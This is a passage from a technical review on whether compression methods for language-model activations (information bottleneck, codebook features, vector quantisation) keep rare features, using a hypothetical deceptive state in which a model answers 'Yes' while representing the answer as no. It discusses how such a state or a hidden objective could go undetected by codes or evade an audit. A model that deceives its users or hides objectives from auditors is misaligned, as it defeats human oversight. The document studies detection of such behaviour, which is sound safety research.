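where $q(t)$ is the share of activations that already have code $t$. The first term favours popular codes, an effect that Strouse and Schwab describe as "rich-get-richer". A code that loses its last activation has a share of zero and a score of minus infinity, so their algorithm never uses it again.

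### One deceptive state, two relevance variables

Suppose a language model is about to answer yes-or-no questions, and its activations are of four types. In the deceptive type, the activation represents the true answer as no, but the model is about to write "Yes". The table gives made-up frequencies and predictions, and the best codes under the deterministic version at $\beta = 10$.

| Activation | Share | Chance that the next token is "Yes" | Harm label | Code when $Y$ is the next token | Code when $Y$ is the harm label |
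|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest yes | 50% | 95% | harmless | A | A |
| Honest no | 39% | 5% | harmless | B | A |
| Honest but unsure | 10% | 50% | harmless | C | A |
| Deceptive yes | 1% | 90% | harmful | A | B |

When $Y$ is the next token, the deceptive state shares a code with the honest yes. A separate code would lengthen the description by 0.071 bits per activation and add only 0.00029 bits of information about the next token, so it would improve the objective only if $\beta$ were above about 244.

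When $Y$ is the harm label, separating the deceptive state uses 0.081 bits and provides exactly 0.081 bits of information about the label, so it is worthwhile at any $\beta$ above 1. The three honest types now share a code because the differences between them, even the difference between yes and no, carry no information about harm.

Rarity matters less here than it did under squared error with limited slots. If the deceptive state occurred once in a million activations instead of once in a hundred, the threshold for the next token would rise from 244 to about 680, and the threshold for the harm label would stay at 1. But if the deceptive state and the honest yes predicted exactly the same tokens, no value of $\beta$ would separate them.

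The assignment rule can also destroy a code that already exists. At $\beta = 100$, the honest yes code gains 5.6 bits over a separate deceptive code because it is used fifty times as often, and loses only 3.0 bits because it predicts worse. The algorithm therefore moves the deceptive activations to the honest code and can never restore their old code.

Training a code on next-token loss makes the next token $Y$, and training a detector on harm labels makes the label $Y$. A code could also be trained to predict both, which in the example keeps all four types apart at $\beta = 10$. It could instead be trained to predict a longer stretch of text, since a lie may change the rest of a conversation more than it changes the next word. If each of the next hundred tokens gave equally weak, independent evidence of deception, the threshold of 244 could fall by up to a factor of 100. Predicting longer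 text needs no labels, but it works only if the deception eventually affects the text.

Harm labels bring back the problem of advance knowledge, because the bottleneck needs examples of $X$ and $Y$ together. Labels can also be wrong. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, give a value of $\beta$ above which the original bottleneck is sure to learn something. For any group of inputs $\Omega$, it is enough for $\beta$ to exceed

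$$\beta_0(\Omega) = \frac{1/p(\Omega) - 1}{\sum_y p(y\mid\Omega)^2/p(y) \; - \; 1}.$$

With perfect labels for the deceptive state, the numerator and denominator are equal, so $\beta_0$ is 1 however rare the state is. If annotators catch only half of the deceptive cases and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones, $\beta_0$ rises to about 6.2. In an experiment on images of the digits 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, for which the formula gives a threshold of about 2.8. Their models, which only approximate the bottleneck, performed at chance until $\beta$ reached 3.25.

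Biologists have seen the same dependence on $Y$ in real data. In *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures*, Gökmen, Pan and colleagues (2026) compress DNA sequences from the bacterium *E. coli* into a few binary codes that predict how active a gene is. The codes pick out sites where proteins bind to the DNA and regulate the gene. Measuring gene activity under a different growth condition changes $Y$, which changes the sites the method finds in the same sequence. A site that the method does not detect under oxidative stress may dominate when the bacteria grow on glucose.

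### Why features enter in steps

Raising $\beta$ relaxes the compression, but the code does not improve evenly. In the example with the next token as $Y$, all four types share one code until $\beta$ reaches 1.76, when the honest no gets its own. The honest but unsure type separates at 4.75, and the deceptive type does not separate until 244.

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, worked out the steps exactly for the original bottleneck when $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian. The optimal code measures certain directions in $X$ and adds noise. Direction $i$ enters at

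$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1-\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the direction's variance that remains once $Y$ is known. If $Y$ accounts for 5% of the variance, $\lambda_i$ is 0.95 and the direction enters at $\beta = 20$. If $Y$ accounts for 0.1%, it enters at 1,000. Below its threshold, a direction has a coefficient of exactly zero. Above the threshold, the coefficient grows smoothly from zero.

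*Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) extended the analysis beyond Gaussian data. At each step, the code gains the strongest correlation between $X$ and $Y$ that remains after accounting for what it already captures. To test this, Wu and Fischer mislabelled images of four digits at different rates. As $\beta$ rose, their models learned the digits in order from the least mislabelled to the most. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the method predicted nine steps and matched many of the visible ones, but seemed to miss some later ones. Wu and Fischer suggest that this may reflect the gap between the true objective and the approximation their models optimise.

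An optimal code below a weakly predictive feature's threshold therefore omits that feature entirely. A probe for the feature on the code would do no better than chance, even if a probe on the raw activation worked well, unless the code keeps something correlated with the feature. A feature that predicts $Y$ strongly can also enter late, because only the predictive information it adds to the code counts. For example, the deceptive state in the table makes "Yes" very likely, but so does the honest yes.

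Finite data make late features harder to find. Gökmen and colleagues stop adding codes when the gain in information falls below the statistical noise. In a sample of 2,500 activations, a meaningless extra code would appear to add roughly 0.0003 bits by chance, about as much as the deceptive state actually adds in the example. Computation can also fail near the thresholds where the number of codes changes. Agmon, Benger and colleagues argue that the standard algorithms take more and more iterations as they approach such a threshold, so a researcher who stops early may miss a feature that is about to enter.

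### Whether networks compress during training

The bottleneck discussed so far is a tool that a researcher applies to activations. Some researchers have argued that ordinary training already causes a similar compression inside the network. If so, a network might discard features that don't help with its training task before anyone tries to interpret it.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, made the best-known case for this. Here $X$ is the network's input, $T$ is the activation of one layer and $Y$ is the correct label. They trained small networks on 4,096 possible inputs with two labels, and repeated the experiment with 50 random starting points. The networks used tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's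 output fell into.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that layers gained information about the label during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small samples of data, and believed that this compression largely explained why deep networks perform well on new inputs.

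*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) found that the compression phase depended mainly on the type of unit. It appeared in networks with tanh units but not in those with linear units or ReLUs. Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the original results with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data for every update, so randomness in the updates can't be the cause. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that ReLU networks performed well on new data without a compression phase.

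Binning explains much of the disagreement. A trained network normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same input. If all 4,096 inputs produce different activations, the layer contains 12 bits about the input, even if training pushes those activations closer together. The estimate falls only when different activations land in the same bins. With 30 bins, every tanh output above about 0.93 falls into the top one, so a tanh unit's outputs for inputs of 2 and 5, which are 0.964 and 0.9999, share a bin. As the weights grow, more outputs crowd into the two end bins and the estimated information drops. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a correction from Goldfeld and colleagues that the 2017 graphs show information about the binned activations, not the activations themselves.

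A fall in the binned estimate of information doesn't prove that the network has erased anything. The estimate is still meaningful, because a later layer or a probe with limited precision may also be unable to distinguish 0.964 from 0.9999.

A narrower form of compression has better support. Saxe and colleagues found that when only part of the input mattered for the task, networks compressed the irrelevant part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. This compression happened during fitting, with no separate compression phase afterwards. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Gabrié and colleagues that found compression in ReLU networks on tasks of this kind. For safety, whether a network keeps a particular feature matters more than its total information about the input, which can rise even as that feature is lost.

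The dispute continues. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still describes training in two phases, while *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to the difficulty of estimating mutual information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* reports clear compression phases under a redefined objective in cases where the standard one shows none, which is further evidence that whether compression is found depends on the measure.

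In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied this question in large language models. They followed the OLMo2 models through training and measured how much information the activations carried about the preceding and following text. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, both quantities first rose, and the activations then moved towards the point where each bit of information about the preceding text yields one bit about the following text. In the model with 1 billion parameters, both quantities also rose at first, but the activations then moved slowly away from that point.

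Conklin and colleagues' estimator compares each activation's direction with a set of random reference directions and ignores the activation's length, so it is a smoothed kind of binning. They present the results as suitable for comparing models, not as measurements of the true information. They also could not estimate information about contexts longer than four tokens, where much of the evidence of a deceptive plan might lie.

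Their comparison of 47 models shows that two models can be about equally compressed but differ in how much they represent about human preferences. Benchmark performance had a correlation of 0.52 with the ratio of output information to input information, and 0.76 with information about which of two answers human raters preferred. Training after the main phase could increase this preference information while barely changing the information about the input.

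### Generalisation is an average

Compression may still help a network perform well on new data. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound on the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. For $n$ training examples, with high probability and leaving out slowly growing factors, the gap is at most of order

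$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;T\mid Y) + I(\phi;S) + 1}{n}}.$$

$I(X;T\mid Y)$ is the information that a layer holds about the input beyond what the label accounts for. $I(\phi;S)$ is the information that $\phi$, the learned function that computes the layer, holds about the training set $S$. An earlier conjecture omitted $I(\phi;S)$, and other researchers found a counterexample, because a network can memorise its training data while its activations stay highly compressed. The conjecture also used $2^{I(X;T)}$, so 20 bits would have counted as about a million instead of 20.

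Wider bins reduce the estimated information but add an error term to the bound, so widening them cannot make the bound arbitrarily small.

Kawaguchi and colleagues then trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The sum of the two information terms, taken at the layer where it was smallest, had a correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss, compared with 0.72 for layer compression alone. In 216 small networks that they constrained to have similar amounts of layer information, the sum's correlation was only 0.41. They conclude that limiting this information is one way to control the gap but isn't necessary.

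A smaller gap between loss on training data and loss on new data is no evidence that a network has kept its rare features. Like average squared error, average loss barely changes when a network mishandles a one-in-a-million state. A network that treats every deceptive case as honest may also make the same error on both sets of data, in which case the error adds nothing to the gap.

Losing such a feature can even tighten the bound. In the four-type example with the next token as $Y$, merging the deceptive state with the honest yes removes 0.0707 bits of $I(X;T\mid Y)$ but only 0.0003 bits of information about the next token. The first reduction tightens the bound if nothing else changes. By this standard, nearly all the information that identifies the deceptive state is superfluous. To find out whether a code has kept the state, a researcher has to measure errors separately on examples that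 contain it.

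## Networks retrained to pass through a few discrete codes

A researcher can compress activations while the network keeps using the originals. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues instead put the compressor inside the network, so that later layers receive the codes instead of the activations. Their method, codebook features, is attractive for safety because anything a layer passes on through a codebook must appear in a short list of active codes. But the network performs well under this restriction only after further training, which produces a different network from the one the researcher set out to study.

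### From an activation to a sum of codes

Let $a$ be an activation and $c_1, \dots, c_C$ the vectors in a codebook of size $C$. The codebook layer first computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}.$$

It then selects the $k$ codes with the highest similarity and replaces the activation with their sum:

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i,$$

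where $S$ is the set of selected codes. Tamkin and colleagues see the strict on/off choice as an advantage over the dictionary methods of the time, in which many units stayed slightly active and could carry information that nobody noticed.

In a transformer, codebooks can be placed on the attention heads, on the outputs of the MLP blocks, or on both. Each attention module has several heads, which gather information from other tokens, and each head can have its own codebook. The codes replace what the head or MLP block would otherwise add to the residual stream, but the stream itself never passes through a codebook. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLP outputs are still added to the stream uncompressed.

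Choosing one code takes $\log_2 C$ bits, so $k$ choices take at most $k \log_2 C$. With 10,000 codes, that is about 13 bits for $k = 1$, 106 for $k = 8$ and 1,329 for $k = 100$. The true capacity is lower because the layer sums the codes, so their order doesn't matter. Tamkin and colleagues count sets instead of sequences and get 14, 91 and 804 bits after rounding up. They compare these figures with the 4,096 bits needed to store an activation of 1,024 numbers at four bits each.

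That comparison overstates how much the attention codebooks compress. In the largest model Tamkin and colleagues trained, each layer has 16 heads, and each head has its own codebook and outputs only 64 numbers. At $k = 8$, the heads in one layer can together transmit 1,456 bits per token, about a third of 4,096. Their summary describes a more than hundredfold reduction in information, which seems to compare one codebook with a full 1,024-number activation at 16 bits per number. For all the heads in a layer, the reduction is about elevenfold.

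### Training through a discrete choice

Networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a number in the network changed slightly. Choosing the top $k$ codes gives no useful gradient, because a slight change in the activation usually leaves the same codes selected and the output unchanged. Occasionally, a slight change selects a different code and the output jumps.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The network makes a discrete choice when it computes its output, but training calculates gradients as if that step were smooth. In the simplest version, the gradient passes back through the codebook layer as if the layer had copied its input. In codebook features, only the selected codes receive gradients. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, use a more elaborate version to choose which neurons and attention units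 stay on. They apply a strict top-$k$ choice in the forward direction and compute gradients from smooth weights that approximate it.

Tamkin and colleagues start from a network that has already finished its ordinary training, add the codebooks, and continue training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(\hat{a},\, \text{sg}(a)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

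The first term is the next-token loss. The second is a reconstruction loss that keeps the selected codes close to the activation they replace. Without it, codes could keep growing and make training unstable, because cosine similarity ignores length. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the activation as a constant in this term, so the reconstruction loss moves only the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that also moving the activations towards the codes would damage the network's abilities.

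Only selected codes receive gradients, so a code that is never selected doesn't improve. In a toy experiment in *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025), the standard training method ended up using only 3% of the codebook. This also limits how well a code can learn a rare feature. The largest codebook model trained for 20,000 steps, with 24 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, or about 490 million tokens including repeats. A one-in-a-million feature would have been active about 490 times, in roughly one step out of 41, and a code reserved for it would have received no gradient on the other steps.

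### A test with known states

To check what the codes represent, Tamkin and colleagues used data whose hidden structure they knew. They generated it with a machine that has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves with equal probability to one of ten others, which were chosen at random in advance. A four-layer transformer with activations of 128 numbers reads the digits one at a time, so it has to infer which state two digits form and which states can follow. The researchers scored a sequence of states by the share of its transitions that the machine allows.

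| Codebooks on | $k$ | Codebook size | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

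Next-token accuracy is low even without codebooks because the next state is random. With one code per codebook on both kinds of component, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, while the share of valid transitions fell by 33 points. A researcher who checked only next-token accuracy would have concluded that the codebooks did almost no harm.

Performance recovered with more codes, but most of the compression was lost. Choosing 128 codes from 20,000 can transmit about 1,110 bits, more than twice the 512 bits needed to store an MLP's 128 output numbers at four bits each. With 16 codes ($k = 16$), the capacity is about 184 bits, and the network still made valid transitions 91.53% of the time. The codebook size also varied between these runs, so the improvement may not be due to $k$ alone.

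Tamkin and colleagues then interpreted the network with $k = 1$ and 63.65% valid transitions. In its last three MLP layers, they found some codes that were active on the second digit of one particular state and others that were active on a particular digit following a particular state. There are 686 such state-and-digit combinations but only 128 neurons in the layer, so the combinations could not each have had their own neuron.

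Tamkin and colleagues then used each state code as a detector for its state. The codes' precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, averaged 97.1%. For each code, they also searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall, which is the share of real cases a detector catches. These neurons averaged 70.5% precision.

A code could track a state without affecting what the network does, so they also replaced the active MLP codes for one state with those for another during processing and let the computation continue. Across 500 random swaps, the network's next-token predictions moved almost all the way to those it makes for the other state. Swapping the codes in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The network evidently stores the state in several MLP layers, so anyone suppressing a harmful state by editing its codes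 would have to find them in each of those layers.

In the first layer, nearly every code stood for a single state or combination, but in later layers several states or combinations often shared a code. Those that shared a code led to much more similar next-token predictions than randomly chosen pairs did. This matches the earlier bottleneck example, in which the deceptive yes and the honest yes shared a code when the relevance variable was the next token.

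Most of the codebook also went unused. Of the 10,000 codes in each MLP codebook, 11 were ever active in the first layer and 1,027 in the second. Starting with a smaller codebook still lowered accuracy, so the codes that end up unused seem to help during training.

### Codebooks in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also trained codebook versions of two language models. One was a single-layer model with 21 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The other was a 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. Both are very small by late-2026 standards, so the results are best read as an early demonstration.

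The small model lost little. After ordinary further training on the stories its loss was 1.57, compared with 1.66 with attention codebooks at $k = 8$ and 1.57 with MLP codebooks at $k = 100$. The cost was higher for the larger model:

| 410-million-parameter model on WikiText | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| Attention codebooks, $k = 8$ | 2.74 | 46.68% |
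| Attention codebooks, $k = 64$ | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| MLP codebooks, $k = 100$ | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| MLP output split into 16 parts, $k = 64$ for each | 2.57 | 48.46% |

A Pythia model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks had a loss of 2.72, so adding attention codebooks at $k = 8$ raised the loss about as much as replacing the model with one less than half its size. The codebook model also generated text at about half the original model's speed with a fast search method, and at less than a third without one.

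Many of its codes had a clear meaning, such as months that follow a preposition, years in the 2000s or names beginning with B. In the story model, one code for fighting was active on "the" in a sentence about a quarrel but not on "quarrel" itself, perhaps because the network stores information on neighbouring tokens. An auditor who checked only the word "quarrel" would have missed the code.

Tamkin and colleagues compared codes with neurons using simple text-matching rules for features such as years beginning with 2. At equal recall, the codes' average precision was over 30% higher than that of the best neurons. They acknowledge that the comparison may favour codes slightly, since they wrote rules only for codes that already seemed to have a clear meaning. Most codes in the single-layer model were understandable, but they write that many in the larger model "appear uninterpretable at a glance".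 They proposed larger codebooks and studying which codes are active together, but did not test whether either would help.

For the steering experiments, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that represent a topic. They took codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in a passage, read the passages, and kept the codes that clearly followed one subject. They then forced these codes to be active while the model wrote, and used word lists to determine whether the text mentioned the topic.

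| Topic (WikiText model) | No steering | One code replaced per codebook | All codes replaced per codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

In the story model, replacing one code per codebook brought a topic into 65% to 100% of stories. The version published in 2024 reports that Tamkin and colleagues could also change the gender of pronouns. These results show that the codes influence what the retrained model writes. They provide little evidence about rare features, because the search selected codes that stay active through most of a passage. The test for whether a story contained a topic was also generous, since the word list for football included "player" and "league".

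### A different network

The main objection for safety work is that the codes describe the retrained network. Tamkin and colleagues concede that "we are interpreting a new network rather than the original one." Suppose a company adds codebooks to its model to check for a hidden objective, continues training, and finds no code that looks suspicious. The original model may still have the objective, since the extra training could have removed it from the retrained one.

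Average loss gives almost no protection against losing a rare behaviour. If a behaviour affects one token in a million, losing it would raise average loss by only 0.00001 even if the loss on those tokens rose by 10, whereas the attention codebooks in the table above raised average loss by 0.33. Training on Wikipedia articles or children's stories also doesn't reward a model for preserving behaviour that appears only when it is, say, working as an agent. Tamkin and colleagues planted no rare behaviour in their models, so their experiments can't show how often one survives. A direct test would be to train a model to misbehave on a rare trigger, retrain it with codebooks on ordinary text, and then check both the behaviour and the codes.

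Keeping the original network and training only the codebooks would avoid the problem, but it worked much worse. The table compares three ways of training attention codebooks, using valid transitions for the state machine and next-token accuracy for the language models.

| | Network and codebooks trained | Only codebooks trained, both losses | Only codebooks trained, reconstruction loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
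| State machine | 96.39% | 58.48% | 43.44% |
| Children's stories | 57.91% | 47.08% | 51.73% |
| WikiText | 46.16% | 31.22% | 28.35% |

This strengthens the objection, because most of the good performance came from changing the network to suit the codes. If a few codes had been enough to describe the original activations, the unchanged network should have performed well with them. However, the experiment may exaggerate the gap, because Tamkin and colleagues did not tune every variant thoroughly and because each layer's errors feed into the next in a 24-layer network. Errors also accumulate with other compressors. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that inserting three sparse autoencoders into an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model gave a loss of 3.55, and inserting seven gave 7.83. Codebooks face an easier task when they are fitted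 to a single layer of an unchanged network and the network does not have to run on them.

Good performance is also weak evidence that two networks work alike inside. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared small transformers that differed only in their activation function. Some used a standard function, and others used SoLU, which Elhage and colleagues designed to make neurons easier to interpret. The test joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a trained linear map. Joining early SoLU layers to late standard layers hurt performance more than the reverse at every layer tested, although any difference between the networks was hard to see on ordinary benchmarks.

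A rare behaviour could also survive the retraining but bypass the codes. The WikiText model that Tamkin and colleagues interpreted has codebooks only on its attention heads. Only attention moves information between tokens, so whatever one token's activation contains about the rest of the text has passed through codes at some point, but the results of the MLPs' own computations have not. An MLP could combine information already at a token into a representation of "this statement is false", and that representation could affect the next word without ever entering a code. If only the MLPs have codebooks, the heads can copy information from earlier tokens uncompressed. Putting codebooks on both prevents these bypasses, but this arrangement badly damaged the state-machine network at $k = 1$.

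Even in a fully covered network, a feature might be hidden in a combination of codes. A choice of eight codes out of 10,000 can carry up to 91 bits, and signaling that the model is being deceptive takes only one bit. Tamkin and colleagues consider complicated combinations unlikely because codes are selected simply by cosine similarity, but they accept that one code can stand for several features.

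How serious these problems are depends on which network people will use. If a company deploys the codebook model, the codes describe the system people use, and losing a harmful behaviour in retraining is a benefit. The remaining concerns are the uncompressed paths, the unreadable codes and the loss of speed and accuracy. If the company deploys the original network, the codes can at most suggest hypotheses to test on it.

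### Larger models and closer tests

Later research has mostly tried other ways to make networks readable. Ferrao and colleagues criticised codebook features for altering the architecture, slowing the model and relying largely on qualitative evidence. Their method restricts a transformer to its most relevant neurons and attention units during training, then removes the restriction, so the finished model has a standard structure and runs at normal speed. In a model with about 3 million parameters, this produced more specialised neurons. The method still changes what the network learns, and because the finished model has no bottleneck, there is no guarantee that a short list of units accounts for its output.

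Quantised hidden states work in larger models. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) uses them in a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest model Tamkin and colleagues tried. But it uses them to improve prediction, and codes that improve prediction don't necessarily mean anything to a person.

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that plays the survival game Crafter and encodes each image of the game with a codebook of 512 entries. For each code, they cut out the parts of the image that most influenced it and measured how similar these cut-outs were to one another. A handful of codes consistently corresponded to things such as grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory, but for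 most codes the cut-outs were barely more alike than randomly chosen ones.

Eaton and colleagues conclude that quantisation alone does not make a network interpretable. The result may not carry over fully to language models, because the agent's codebook learned to reconstruct whole images and every code could depend on the entire image. They also concentrated on frequent codes, reasoning that rare ones, even if consistent, would appear too seldom to be useful. But rare codes are the ones most worth checking when looking for a rare dangerous state.

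The largest recent attempt to build readability into training is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Just before its output, the model represents its state using named concepts from a library of over 33,000. Unlike codebook features, these concepts come from labelled text, so researchers know what each is supposed to mean. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computation, the performance lost by adding concepts did not grow with scale.

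Steerling-8B is a counterexample to the claim that readable networks must be weak, but information can still bypass its named concepts. Part of the model's state is classed as unknown, and some of each prediction goes through a residual path. Madsen and colleagues find that more of the prediction goes through the concepts in larger models. However, a rare behaviour could make up a tiny part of the remainder, and the average share that goes through the concepts would not reveal it.

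Other researchers have tried to keep the retrained network close to the original. Chen and colleagues insert a finished sparse autoencoder into a model, freeze it, and train small additions to the model's weights so that its predictions match those of the original. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, this removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss the autoencoder had caused. These experiments changed only the layers after the autoencoder, so the activations it receives are identical to the original model's. The codes therefore still describe the original network up to that layer, which answers part of the objection. In a separate check, the adapted model's later activations were slightly closer to the original's than they had been before adaptation.

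The improvement is again an average, and the loss worsened on 37% of tokens. An auditor would want to know whether those included the tokens that matter to the audit. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some uses.

A more ambitious approach trains a readable network from scratch and then links it to an existing one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, trains transformers in which most connections between units are zero, so that it is easier to trace how they perform a task. It then trains "bridges" that translate between the sparse network's activations and those of an ordinary network at each layer, so that the sparse network can stand in for the ordinary one. The bridge results are preliminary. In a post with the same title, the researchers say that sparse networks are extremely expensive to train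 and that the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models directly.

Evidence on how far people can trust these networks is mixed. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used language models to write and check explanations of individual weights, and found workable explanations for 17–35% of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers, compared with 5–9% in ordinary ones. But a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents four lines of evidence that the simple mechanisms extracted from sparse networks can misrepresent how those networks compute their answers. If so, explanations carried over a bridge to an ordinary network would contain the same error.

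## Codebooks fitted to stored activations, and their rarely used codes

A researcher can also fit a codebook to activations recorded from a finished network, without changing the network. The codes then describe the network people actually use, which answers the main objection to codebook features. TRACE, a harm detector, uses codes of this kind. But most of these methods give each activation a single code. A rare feature is visible only if the activations that contain it get their own code, and the fitting procedure may not favor giving them one.

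### The vector-quantised autoencoder

The usual tool is the vector-quantised autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, which has three parts. An encoder $E$ transforms the recorded activation $h$, a quantiser replaces the result with the nearest code $c_q$, and a decoder $g$ reconstructs the activation from that code. Apart from small differences in notation, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, give the training loss as

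$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - g(c_q)\|^2 + \|\text{sg}(E(h)) - c_q\|^2 + \beta\,\|E(h) - \text{sg}(c_q)\|^2.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second moves each code towards the encoder outputs that select it. The third is the commitment loss, which keeps the encoder's outputs close to their codes. As in codebook features, sg is the stop-gradient, and training uses a straight-through estimator. Many versions drop the second term and set each code to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

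If the encoder and decoder leave their inputs unchanged, the method reduces to k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means assigns every point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. This is simple enough that we can work out exactly when a small group of activations gets its own code.

### Five points against ten thousand

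Suppose 10,000 activations form two clusters of 5,000 each, very far apart, and five more activations form a tight third cluster. Each large cluster spreads along one direction with a standard deviation of 1. The five activations lie at distance $D$ from the center of one large cluster, at right angles to its spread.

With two centres, each large cluster gets one. Placing a third centre on the five points removes about $5D^2$ of squared error. Using it to split a large cluster in half removes a share $2/\pi$ of that cluster's error of 5,000, or about 3,183. The five points therefore get the centre only if

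$$5D^2 > 3{,}183, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad D > 25.2.$$

Anyone looking at a plot would notice the small cluster at a fraction of that distance. More centres lower the threshold, because each further split of a large cluster saves less:

| Number of centres | Distance at which the five points get their own |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 25.2 |
| 5 or 6 | 13.2 |
| 7 or 8 | 8.5 |
| 9 or 10 | 6.1 |

The threshold grows with the square root of the ratio between the cluster sizes. If the large clusters held a hundred times as many points, the group of five would need to be 252 standard deviations away to get one of the three centres. Real activations also vary in many directions, so there are more worthwhile ways to split the common clusters. This makes the lower rows of the table optimistic.

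Even beyond the threshold, the algorithm may not find the best solution. If it starts from three randomly chosen points, they include one of the five about 0.15% of the time. If no centre starts among the five, they usually join the nearest large cluster and barely move its mean. A common variant, k-means++, tends to choose starting points far from those already chosen. Once it has a point in each large cluster, it picks the third from the small cluster about 14% of the time at a distance of 25.2, and 71% of the time at a distance of 100.

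### Dead codes

Based on the table, a larger codebook seems better, but the extra codes often get little or no use. In codebook collapse, only some of the codes are regularly assigned to activations, and *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) notes that the problem can be especially severe in large codebooks. A code that is no longer assigned to any activation is called dead.

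Lu and colleagues attribute rarely used codes to changes in the encoder during training. Each update shifts the encoder's outputs for all activations, including those outside the current batch, but only the selected codes move with them. By the time a neglected code's activations appear in another batch, their outputs may be closer to a different code. The neglected code then gets no updates, and the gap between it and the encoder's outputs grows.

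In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) report measurements that are consistent with this account. They fitted 400 codes to activations from RoBERTa, a small language model, and tracked perplexity, the number of equally used codes that would give the same entropy. When the encoder passed activations through unchanged, perplexity stayed near 238 throughout training, but reconstruction error was the worst of the versions tested. When the encoder replaced the activations completely, perplexity began at 1.2, reached only 15 after 30 passes through the data, and eventually rose to 147. Raising the commitment loss weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 also cut perplexity from 210 to 24, so this weight needs to be chosen carefully.

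Most of the many remedies for codebook collapse aim to keep codes in frequent use. This differs from covering rare features, because a code reserved for a rare feature should be unused nearly all the time.

Utilisation losses penalise uneven use of codes. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) points out that a codebook can use every code and still assign almost everything to one of them, so it requires use to be balanced as well as complete. Rewarding balance favours splitting common groups over giving a rare feature its own code. If 400 codes each cover 0.25% of activations, splitting one of those groups in half raises the entropy of code use about 200 times as much as separating out a one-in-a-million feature. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) instead trains the codes to follow the same distribution as the data and reaches 100% utilisation.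 If 400 codes were allotted in proportion to frequency, a one-in-a-million feature's share would be 0.0004 of a code, too little for it to get its own.

Whether resetting a rarely used code helps depends on where the code is moved. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) resets a code that has had too few assignments over ten batches to an average of recent encoder outputs, and this average will normally lie among common activations. According to Lu and colleagues, the audio compressor SoundStream resets codes to random vectors from the current batch, so a rare feature receives reset codes only in proportion to how often it occurs.

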